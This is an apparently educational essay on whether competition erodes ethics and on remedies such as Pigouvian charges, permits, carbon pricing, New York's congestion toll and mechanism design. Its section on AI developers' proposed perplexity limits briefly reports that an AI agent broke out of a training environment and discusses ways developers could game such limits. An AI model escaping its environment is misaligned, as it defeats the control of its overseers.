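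They estimate that a randomly chosen design could plausibly give anything from a fairly large harmful effect (−0.48) to a moderate beneficial one (0.31). That applies to the mouse experiment too. One of the 45 teams wrote in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers of its number-guessing game had become more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations. Perhaps losing corrupts people more than competing does, but the team looked for this pattern after the fact and nobody had yet replicated it.

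These experiments are evidence about people's character, but the argument for system-level change mostly doesn't depend on it. Participants competed with strangers for small sums, and none could go bankrupt for being honest. Even if competition had no effect on anyone's morals, selection would still favour companies that cut corners.

### Competition with and without falling prices

Andrei Shleifer, who helped develop the model of private prisons, argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition can push companies into practices such as child labour, bribery and manipulating earnings. A manufacturer that employs children has lower costs and can undercut its rivals, so owners who object to child labour must either use it or risk losing their business. Shleifer thinks people are wrong to blame greed for conduct that competition explains just as well.

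He is more optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and to support laws that require it. His argument partly supports system-level change, since much of the improvement comes through laws. It also suggests that suppressing competition to improve ethics would reduce the wealth that helps support ethical conduct.

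Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *The Morality of Markets* (2024), argue that intense competition need not erode the ethics of ordinary profitable companies. A simple case with two shops that share 100 customers equally shows why. Cutting a corner would save $1 per customer, which a shop could pass on as a lower price.

| Competition | Profit per customer | Customers gained from the lower price | Total gain from cutting the corner |
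|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $20 | 2.5 | $50 |
| Strong | $2 | 25 | $50 |

Strong competition makes customers easier to win, but it also makes each one less valuable. The two effects cancel out, so an owner who weighs the $50 against the harm faces the same choice in both markets. A charge would reduce the temptation in both, but weakening competition would not.

Dewatripont and Tirole find an exception for very ethical suppliers and charities. A shop whose scruples cost it an extra $10 per customer can survive where shops normally make $20 per customer, but not where they make $2. Strong competition may therefore drive out the most ethical companies without changing ordinary ones.

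The reasoning also depends on prices being able to fall. If they are fixed, each customer stays just as valuable when competition increases, and companies have to attract customers in other ways. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, which limits what garages can charge for them. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Free apps may be in a similar position, because their price is already zero and cannot fall.

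### When one company can hold back alone

A company that holds back when its competitors don't can recover the cost if buyers know about it and care. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) put Fair Trade labels on coffee in an American grocery chain and compared sales with those under a meaningless label. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10 per cent. When the researchers also raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8 per cent increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent after a 9 per cent increase. So some buyers will pay for good conduct, but a company that sells to the others has to absorb the cost. Buyers also need to see what they are paying for, and a label can help them do that with coffee but not with a nursing home's night staffing.

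Market power also helps, because a company can accept higher costs without losing many customers if they have no close alternative. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, while its main rivals continued. It gave up about $2 billion a year in sales, which it could afford because it earned most of its money elsewhere. Customers who had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 per cent more likely than other smokers to stop buying them. But most smokers bought their cigarettes at another shop, and the company's own researchers estimated that total cigarette sales fell by only about 1 per cent in states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacy market.

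Restraint is also easier with few rivals, because they can watch one another. Suppose the two firms in the game compete every year, and A will take care until it catches B cutting corners, then cut corners forever. If B cuts corners, it gains 4 a year until A notices and loses 3 a year afterwards. If B values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, it will take care if A would notice within five years, but cut corners if A would need six.

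This kind of restraint needs no charge, but it is fragile. With 50 firms, one is much more likely to cheat unnoticed, and the others can punish a cheat only by cutting corners themselves, which hurts every firm. A newcomer may never join in. If the firms write their understanding down, they may also break competition law, which in many countries restricts even well-meant agreements between rivals.

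### Do appeals to individuals get in the way of rules?

Restraint sometimes works, but the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2023) that asking for it can do harm. They contrast policies that try to change individuals' behaviour within the existing system with policies that change the system. They think that researchers, including themselves, have focused on individuals for too long, and that this work has had small results and drawn attention and support away from taxes and regulation.

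"Nudges", which change how a choice is presented without changing prices or banning anything, seem to have small effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers, but by only 1.4 points when two large American nudge units tried them at scale.

Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies encourage the focus on individuals because it suits them. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea that people should calculate their personal carbon footprint. Some experimental evidence suggests that this focus can reduce support for rules. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also support a nudge that signed households up for green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people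 how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

Critics replied that governments can do both. Many countries reduced smoking with a mix of taxes, advertising bans, warnings and help for people trying to quit. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, argued that the possibility of a larger reform is a poor reason to reject a smaller one, especially if the larger one has no chance of passing. Others pointed out that a government needs public support before it can introduce a tax, and that winning support means changing individual minds.

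Chater and Loewenstein wrote mainly about consumers and citizens. Evidence about companies comes from experiments that Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) ran with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning that companies had adopted modest voluntary measures, especially when the whole industry had joined in. A voluntary pledge can therefore do harm if it delays a rule that would have achieved more. But these were survey experiments, and it is less clear how often pledges have delayed real laws. A pledge can also make a rule easier to pass by showing that it would be affordable.

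### AI developers look for a common limit

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have recently argued that their own industry needs system-level change. Anthropic had committed to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

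In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a similar case. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. In September, the company paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a training environment, and it says the pause set it back against its competitors. A leading developer can evidently hold back alone for a while, but OpenAI does not want to rely on that.

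OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as the yardstick. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is when predicting tokens in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a lower number means better prediction. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki suggests that developers commit not to pass a common perplexity limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

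Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's scores on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks perplexity has drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

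This omission is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in OpenAI's perplexity scores. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025.

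Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (52 per cent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because developers would have more reason to work on whatever the limit left out. Kaplan worries that they would turn to reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

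Comparing companies is difficult too. Suppose two models each give the word "unhelpful" one chance in eight. The first treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 8. The second splits it into three tokens and gives each a chance of one half, so its perplexity is 2, because ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The models predict the word equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look more advanced. Measuring uncertainty per letter would remove much of this problem.

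Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, such as training on data that makes the model predict ordinary text slightly worse. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, so capabilities could jump if it were later relaxed or one company broke it.

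Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worthwhile because it would gain time and developers could improve it later. They would prefer to restrict progress in training methods as well.

An agreement without penalties leaves the profits in the two-firm game's table unchanged, so each developer still gains by breaking it. Publishing scores makes restraint somewhat easier to sustain, because there are few leading developers and each can see sooner if another has gone ahead. But this works only if the scores are reported honestly. OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

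## Can companies be charged for the harm they cause?

A charge for harm changes what is profitable, unlike OpenAI's proposed limit. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made the case for such charges in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and economists later named them after him. Medema (2020) notes that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already treated harm to outsiders as evidence against leaving markets alone, but hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it might do more damage than the market.

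### How accurate does the charge have to be?

For the factory with two designs, even a very rough charge would make the less harmful design more profitable. Design A earns 5 more than design B and does 50 more damage, so B becomes more profitable once the owner has to pay for more than a tenth of the damage. If the owner pays for a fifth, A earns 8 and B earns 13. B remains profitable until the charge reaches one and a half times the damage.

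Getting a company to decide correctly whether to produce at all requires a more accurate charge. If A were the only possible design, the factory should not open, because it would lower welfare by 10. But with a charge of a quarter of the damage, the company would still earn 5 by opening it.

A charge on pollution should equal the damage the pollution does. Suppose each ton of smoke does $45 of damage, and a factory can avoid the first ton for $10, the second for another $20, the third for another $30 and so on. If the factory has to pay $45 for each ton it emits, it will avoid the first four tons, because each costs less than $45 to avoid, and pay the charge on the rest.

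| Charge per ton | Tons avoided | Damage prevented | Cost to the factory | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1 | $45 | $10 | $35 |
| $45 | 4 | $180 | $100 | $80 |
| $95 | 9 | $405 | $450 | −$45 |

The charge also has to apply to the right thing. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, pointed out that Pigou and others had assumed a tax on the factory's product, when in general the tax should be on the smoke. Designs A and B make the same amount of the same product, so a tax on the product would cost the owner the same under either design, and A would still earn 5 more than B.

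### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that a charge may be unnecessary when the people involved can bargain at little cost. If the factory's neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least 60 to run design A, so the owner builds B and pays them 10. If the owner instead has a right to pollute, the neighbours can offer the owner 20 to build B, which leaves the owner 15 better off and the neighbours 30 better off. The owner builds B in both cases, but who pays depends on who holds the legal right.

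Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive. He won the Nobel prize for his work on transaction costs, the costs of negotiating, writing and enforcing contracts (Ruffin, *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*). Two farmers can settle a dispute over a stray cow, but if 50,000 people live downwind of a factory, somebody has to find them, agree on a sum and collect it, and each of them would rather leave the others to pay. Nobody bargaining for people born in 2090 can be certain what they would accept.

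Coase also observed that the victim can sometimes avoid the harm more cheaply than the polluter. Suppose smoke does $100,000 of damage to a laundry that dries sheets outdoors. A filter would cost the factory $80,000, and indoor dryers would cost the laundry $30,000. A charge of $100,000 would make the factory buy the filter, which wastes $50,000 compared with buying the dryers. The right charge is $30,000, the cost of the smoke to a laundry that responds sensibly. Ruffin concludes that we cannot use theory to choose between remedies without a detailed look at the institutions in each case.

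### Buchanan's warning

A charge equal to the damage can also close a business that does more good than harm. Suppose a company makes a profit of 15, gives its customers a consumer surplus of 30 and causes 40 of damage, so it adds 5 to welfare. If it has to pay for all its damage and cannot raise its price, it loses 25 and closes. This happens because the company pays for the harm it does to outsiders but isn't paid for its customers' surplus.

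James Buchanan raised this problem in 1969 for monopolists. A monopolist already sells too little to keep its price high, and a charge makes it sell even less. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, agree that the charge raises welfare in a competitive market. They show that it may also do so under monopoly if the monopoly distorts the market only slightly.

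One remedy is to pair the charge with a fixed refund. If the company gets back 30 however much it pollutes, it earns 5 and stays open, and it still saves the full charge on every ton it doesn't emit. But a refund of 45 would keep design A open too, so the government has to know which businesses are worth saving. Buchanan's warning matters most for products that are hard to replace. When a steel mill closes, its customers can usually buy similar steel from another supplier and lose little.

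### Taxes, permits, liability and accounts

The simplest charge is a tax on each ton of pollution. A government can instead issue a fixed number of permits to pollute and let companies trade them. Suppose two power stations must each cut a ton, at a cost of $20 a ton for the first and $80 a ton for the second. If a permit sells for $50, the first station cuts two tons and sells its spare permit to the second. Each is $30 better off than if it had cut its own ton. A tax of $50 a ton would lead to the same cuts. But if the government misjudges what cuts will cost, a tax leads to more or less pollution than intended, while permits trade at a higher or lower price than intended.

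Permit markets may also work less neatly than this example suggests. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) models a tax and a permit market that reach the same total emissions, with permits traded through intermediaries. Under the tax, high-emission companies cut emissions by about 65 per cent and cleaner ones by 52 per cent. In the permit market, each group keeps roughly its old share of emissions.

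Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. The government does not need to estimate the damage in advance, but victims have to show who caused it, and the company has to be able to pay. Suppose a chemical company with assets of $100 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It will not spend $4 million a year on equipment that would prevent the accident.

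Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the company must insure for the full $1 billion, an insurer will charge about $10 million a year without the equipment and very little with it, so the company buys the equipment. The premium then works like a Pigouvian charge on risk. Insurers must be able to tell safe customers from dangerous ones, which is hard for a new technology without a record of accidents. Where they can, the effect may be large. Michigan closed a public fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that leaks then became more than 20 per cent less frequent.

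Some reformers would deduct the charge from a company's reported profit. In Critical Takes' *Making corporations account for harm* (2026), Jeremy Nicholls, a founder of Social Value International, proposes that companies record in their accounts what it would cost to compensate the people they harm. Accounting standards already let directors record an obligation that no court would enforce, if they publicly accept responsibility and others expect them to pay. Nicholls wants to make this a requirement. A company that drains a town's water would then report less profit, and investors would have a reason to move their money. Nicholls concedes that some harms are too hard to estimate and would be left out at first.

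I doubt that recording harm as a cost in a company's accounts would achieve much unless the company had to pay it. Investors who care only about cash would add the cost back, as they add back the founder's borrowing in Stein's model. Companies would also estimate the cost themselves.

### Does a carbon price reduce emissions?

Governments have tried carbon pricing more widely than any other charge for harm. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) combined 80 studies that estimated the effects of 21 schemes on emissions. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 per cent compared with what would have happened otherwise. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the average to 6.8 per cent. The uncorrected estimates were 13.1 per cent for China's regional pilot schemes,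 7.3 per cent for the European Union's permit market and 5.4 per cent for British Columbia's tax.

Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, think the evidence for these results is much weaker than it looks. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues had excluded studies with a high risk of bias in one test and studies too noisy to detect a realistic effect in another. Excluding both kinds at once reduced the number of schemes with clear emissions cuts from 17 to 13. A stricter test of noise, based on each scheme's own average effect, left nine. Eight were the Chinese pilots, which the analysis treats as a single group. The ninth was a permit market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, where the average price was only $3 a ton and cheap shale gas was also replacing coal.

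Piseddu and colleagues add that the same noise prevents anyone from concluding that carbon pricing fails. Half the schemes had prices of $12 a ton or less, and the effect of such a small incentive is hard to separate from those of changing fuel prices and other policies. Separate research shows that people burn less fuel when it costs more, so I think carbon prices probably reduce emissions, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A higher price can reduce emissions more where a substitute is readily available. Marion Leroutier (2022) compared British power stations with a weighted mix of those in other European countries. She estimated that an additional British carbon charge kept the industry's emissions 20 to 26 per cent lower on average from 2013 to 2017, largely because gas replaced coal.

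Most greenhouse gas emissions still carry no price. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29 per cent of the world's emissions at an average of nearly $21 a ton. That averages about $6 a ton across all emissions, while Allcott and colleagues and Greenstone and colleagues put the damage at $190 a ton. The share of carbon dioxide emissions covered has grown from 7 per cent in 2010 to about 30 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

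In the simulations in *Estimating the CO2 emission and revenue effects of carbon pricing*, an OECD working paper, a carbon price alone does not bring emissions to net zero, even at about €1,000 a ton by the late 2030s. The paper calls for other policies as well, including support for clean technology.

### New York's congestion charge

A driver who enters a crowded street slows everyone else down, an externality. Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter southern Manhattan at busy times, and trucks more. The MTA, which runs the toll and the city's public transport, reported in its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) that 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone from January to October. Speeds in and around the zone were 4.6 per cent higher than a year earlier.

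Comparing one year with the next can mislead, because traffic also changes for other reasons. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other American cities. They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent, with little effect on consumer spending. Roads outside the zone sped up too, especially those that lead into it. The gain on each trip outside the zone was small, but there are so many of these trips that they account for most of the benefit to drivers. An earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), put drivers' total gain at $14.3 million a week or more, before the city spent any of the revenue.

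The toll did not noticeably clean the air. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compared a year of measurements with a prediction of pollution without the toll, based on a busy road where nobody expected traffic to change. Pollution did not differ significantly from the prediction, either inside the zone or in neighbourhoods where residents had feared diverted trucks. Spangler's *Congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (2026) reports that an earlier Cornell University study found a 22 per cent fall in daily peaks of fine particles. A fall that large is hard to attribute to the toll, because traffic produces only about 14 per cent of the city's fine-particle emissions.

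The toll is itself a rough proxy for congestion, since a driver who circles the zone all day pays the same as one who parks immediately. It still did what its designers mainly wanted. It also survived the Trump administration's attempt to end it, which a federal judge ruled unlawful in March 2026. The administration appealed in June (Yemi, *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge's 'breathtaking' rebuke*). Yet on 18 November it offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic projects, which can include congestion charges (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

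### A levy that changed the recipe

Britain's levy on soft drinks, announced in 2016 and in force since April 2018, was designed to change what companies make. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams and nothing below that. A company whose drink contained 10 grams could avoid the levy entirely by cutting the sugar to 4.9 grams.

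Many companies cut the sugar in their drinks before the levy began. Peter Scarborough and colleagues (2020) tracked the drinks on sale in British supermarkets and found that the share with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml fell from 49 per cent in 2015 to 15 per cent in early 2019. Customers could keep buying the same brand and consume less sugar, much as the customers of design B get the same product with less smoke. The effect on health is harder to establish. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower than earlier trends implied, but found no such change among boys or younger children.

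Companies also have no tax incentive to keep cutting sugar once a drink is below the bottom threshold. The maker of a drink with 4.9 grams of sugar pays no more tax than the maker of one with none. In November 2025 the government announced that it would lower the bottom threshold to 4.5 grams from 2028.

### When competitors are abroad

If Europe taxes steelmakers' emissions and other countries do not, some production and its emissions may move to those countries. Economists call this leakage. Suppose a charge leads a European mill to cut its emissions by 400 tons. Of these, 250 come from cleaner production and 150 from losing sales to a dirtier foreign mill, whose emissions rise by 200. That increase offsets half of the European cut.

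Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 modelling studies and found that leakage averaged 14 per cent. Studies of what companies actually did have found less. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found no sign that multinational companies moved emissions out of Europe in response to its permit market between 2007 and 2014. But permits were cheap for much of that time, and the industries most exposed to foreign competition got many of their permits free.

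Free permits work like the fixed refund in Buchanan's case and cost the government revenue. The European Union is replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. Since 1 January 2026, they have owed a charge on cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. In February 2027, they will start buying certificates to pay it. The charge will rise until 2034 as European producers lose their free permits.

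Once the charge applies in full, an importer will owe €160 on steel whose production emitted 2 tons of carbon dioxide, at a permit price of €80 a ton. If the exporting country already charges €30 a ton, the importer will owe only €100. This gives other countries a reason to introduce a carbon price, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. In Branger and Quirion's review, border charges lowered average leakage from 14 to 6 per cent. Border charges do not help European companies that sell abroad, and a foreign producer can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

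A border charge covers only a few goods, so most countries lose little by not pricing carbon. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive: a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings it only 3 of benefit, while the rest of the world gains 27. The country would lose 7 by cutting emissions, so it will not act alone. But if staying outside the club costs it 8 in tariffs, it will join.

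In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, voluntary agreements without penalties achieved very little. Tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in all of them. A club would also need enough large members at the start for the tariff to be an effective penalty, and a general tariff would conflict with existing trade rules. Countries outside the club might retaliate, which the model leaves out.

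### Who ends up paying?

Companies pass much of a charge on to their customers, and poorer people spend a larger share of their income on fuel and other goods that take a lot of energy to produce. Suppose companies pass on all of a carbon charge of $50 a ton. A household with an income of $20,000 that causes 6 tons of emissions pays $300, or 1.5 per cent of its income. A household with an income of $200,000 that causes 20 tons pays $1,000, or 0.5 per cent.

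The usual reply is to return the revenue in equal shares. If the average household causes 10 tons of emissions, each household gets $500, so the poorer household gains $200 and the richer one loses $500. Both still save $50 for each ton they avoid, because the $500 does not depend on their own emissions. Poorer households gain on average, but one that drives long distances and heats an old house can still lose.

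Governments often want to spend the money on something else. New York spends its toll revenue on public transport, which also helps people who cannot afford to drive. According to the World Bank's *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025), governments earmarked over half of carbon revenue in 2024 for environmental, infrastructure and development projects.

Returning the money does not guarantee public support either. Canada paid most of the revenue from its federal fuel charge back to households, yet Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that many Canadians underestimated what they received and that the payments did little to make the charge popular. The government stopped charging consumers in April 2025. That decision was the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing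 revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

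## What if the regulator does not know the true costs and benefits?

A government needs facts that other people know better to set a charge or a limit on pollution. A factory knows roughly what running more cleanly would cost, and its neighbours know what clean air is worth to them. Both may gain by misreporting. If the government allows more pollution where cleaning is expensive, the factory will exaggerate its costs. If each town pays for a clean-up based on the benefit it reports, the towns will understate their benefits and may fail to fund a clean-up they all want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives a similar example from insurance, in which well-insured workers claim to be sick to reduce their workload.

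A charge on pollution avoids part of this problem. If every ton does the same damage, the government can set the charge without knowing what cleanup costs. But the damage from one more ton often depends on how much pollution there already is. The right charge then depends on how much the factory will clean up, which depends on its costs.

### A price or a cap?

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman gave a rule for a government that must choose a single charge or a single cap before it learns the true costs. It should choose a charge if the cost of cleaning up one more ton rises faster than the benefit falls, and a cap if the benefit falls faster than the cost rises. As a formula,

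advantage of a charge = σ²(c − d) ÷ 2c²

where c is how much more each ton costs to clean up than the one before, d is how much less good it does, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost.

Suppose the government expects the tenth ton of clean-up to cost $50 and do $50 of good, so it aims for ten tons. Each ton costs $5 more than the one before. It is equally likely that every ton will cost $10 more than expected or that every ton will cost $10 less. Under a cap, the factory cleans up ten tons either way. Under a charge of $50, it cleans up eight tons if costs are high and twelve if they are low. The table compares the charge with the cap.

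| | Clean-up cost | Benefit if d is $1 | Benefit if d is $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High costs, two tons fewer | −$110 | −$102 | −$140 |
| Low costs, two tons more | +$90 | +$98 | +$60 |

If d is $1, the charge does $8 better than the cap whatever the costs are. If d is $20, it does $30 worse. A charge lets the factory clean up less when cleaning is expensive, which is sensible only if the tons it leaves do little extra damage.

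A charge suits carbon dioxide because the damage depends on the amount that has built up over decades, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm from the next ton. A cap is better for a river that a little more pollution would make too dirty for swimming. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue that needs a certain number of planes. If the government offers a price per flight, it may get too few planes, which would be a disaster, or pay for planes it cannot use.

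Uncertainty about the benefits does not affect the choice between a charge and a cap, unless costs and benefits tend to be high at the same time, in which case it favours a cap. When many factories have different costs, a charge has an advantage because those that can clean up cheaply will do more, though tradable permits give a cap the same advantage. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the rule also works for several governments whose pollution affects one another, if their uncertainties are independent.

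The rule assumes the charge has one fixed rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that the government could instead charge for each ton according to the damage that ton does. In the example where d is $20, the factory would clean up 9.6 tons if costs were high and 10.4 if they were low. Both amounts are the best possible, and the result is $2 better than under the cap. Even if the damage is uncertain, charging for each ton according to its expected damage does better than a cap, provided damage and clean-up costs are unrelated.

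Weitzman thought such schedules would be too complicated. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already read their income tax from a table. Their argument is convincing for a single factory but less so for many, because the damage from one factory's last ton depends on what the others emit. No factory would know its exact rate until all of them had reported.

### Rules that reward honesty

A government that relies on such a schedule still has to know the expected damage. When only the neighbours know how much they would gain from cleaner air, the government needs rules that give them a reason to tell the truth.

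Mechanism design began with Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960. In 1972 he introduced incentive compatibility, which means that each participant does best by reporting their private information truthfully. Later in the 1970s, researchers developed the revelation principle, according to which any outcome people reach by playing their best strategies under some set of rules can also be reached under rules that ask them for their information and make honesty their best strategy.

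Suppose buyers at an auction do best by bidding half of what a painting is worth to them. The auctioneer could instead ask each buyer for the full value and enter half of it as the bid. A buyer who thinks the painting is worth $1,000 would then report $1,000, because any other report would lead to a bid she had already rejected in the original auction. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) makes the same argument.

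The principle makes it possible to prove that a goal cannot be achieved without examining every conceivable set of rules, because if no honest mechanism achieves the goal, no mechanism does. It does not guarantee that people will reach the good outcome, since the same rules may also have worse equilibria. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that Vladimir Burkov developed a corresponding idea, the "fair play principle", in Moscow from 1969. The Soviet and Western researchers did not cite each other at first.

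### Paying each party what it adds

The best-known honest mechanism is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. Suppose a clean-up would be worth $40 million to the town of Upton and $30 million to the town of Norton, and would cost a factory $50 million. It should go ahead because it would add $20 million to welfare. The government doesn't know these figures, so it asks each party to report its own and orders the clean-up if the reported benefits exceed the reported cost.

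The payments make each party's gain equal to what it adds to the total. Without Upton, the benefit would be only 30, so there would be no clean-up and the total would be zero. Upton therefore adds 20. The clean-up is worth 40 to Upton, so it pays 20 and gains 20. The clean-up wouldn't happen without Norton's 30 either, so Norton must also gain 20 and pays 10. The factory is needed too, so it must receive 70 for work that costs it 50.

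| | Benefit or cost | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upton | 40 | Pays 20 | 20 |
| Norton | 30 | Pays 10 | 20 |
| Factory | −50 | Receives 70 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 40 short | 60 |

Upton's payment is the factory's cost minus Norton's benefit, so it does not depend on what Upton reports. Upton's report affects only whether the clean-up happens. The next table shows what Upton would gain from different reports if the clean-up were really worth 40 to it, and if it were worth 15.

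| Upton's report | Clean-up? | Upton pays | Gain if worth 40 | Gain if worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | Yes | 20 | 20 | −5 |
| 40 | Yes | 20 | 20 | −5 |
| 60 | Yes | 20 | 20 | −5 |

Telling the truth is at least as good as lying in both cases, and the same is true for the factory. It receives 70, the sum of the towns' reported benefits, whether it reports its true cost of 50 or claims 60. If it reported 75, it would lose the job and its gain of 20. If the job cost 80 and the factory reported 60 to get the work, it would lose 10. This holds whether or not the other parties are honest, so truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

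The scheme is 40 short because each of the three parties is essential to the clean-up. Each of them therefore gains the full 20 that the clean-up adds, which makes 60, but the clean-up creates only 20. Somebody outside the scheme has to pay the missing 40, because if the government charged the towns more when they reported larger benefits, they would have a reason to understate them.

### Four wishes that conflict

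We could try to cover the shortfall with fees. Each party's fee can depend on what the other parties report without giving that party a reason to lie. But such fees cannot balance the budget in every case, as an example with one town and one factory shows. The town pays the factory's cost and the factory receives the town's benefit, so the shortfall is the difference. Suppose both figures could be anything from 0 to 100, and consider four possibilities.

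| Town's benefit | Factory's cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 (no clean-up) |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |

The town's fee can depend only on the factory's cost, and the factory's fee only on the town's benefit. Each benefit and each cost appears once in the top two rows and once in the bottom two. Both pairs of rows must therefore bring in the same total in fees, but the shortfalls add up to 20 in one pair and 30 in the other.

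Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no other kind of scheme avoids this problem. Any scheme that makes telling the truth a dominant strategy and always leads to the efficient decision must consist of payments like those above plus fees of this kind. The proof assumes that the parties could have any valuations and that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much it pays. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to many narrower ranges of valuations. A government therefore cannot guarantee efficiency, a balanced budget and truth as a dominant strategy together.

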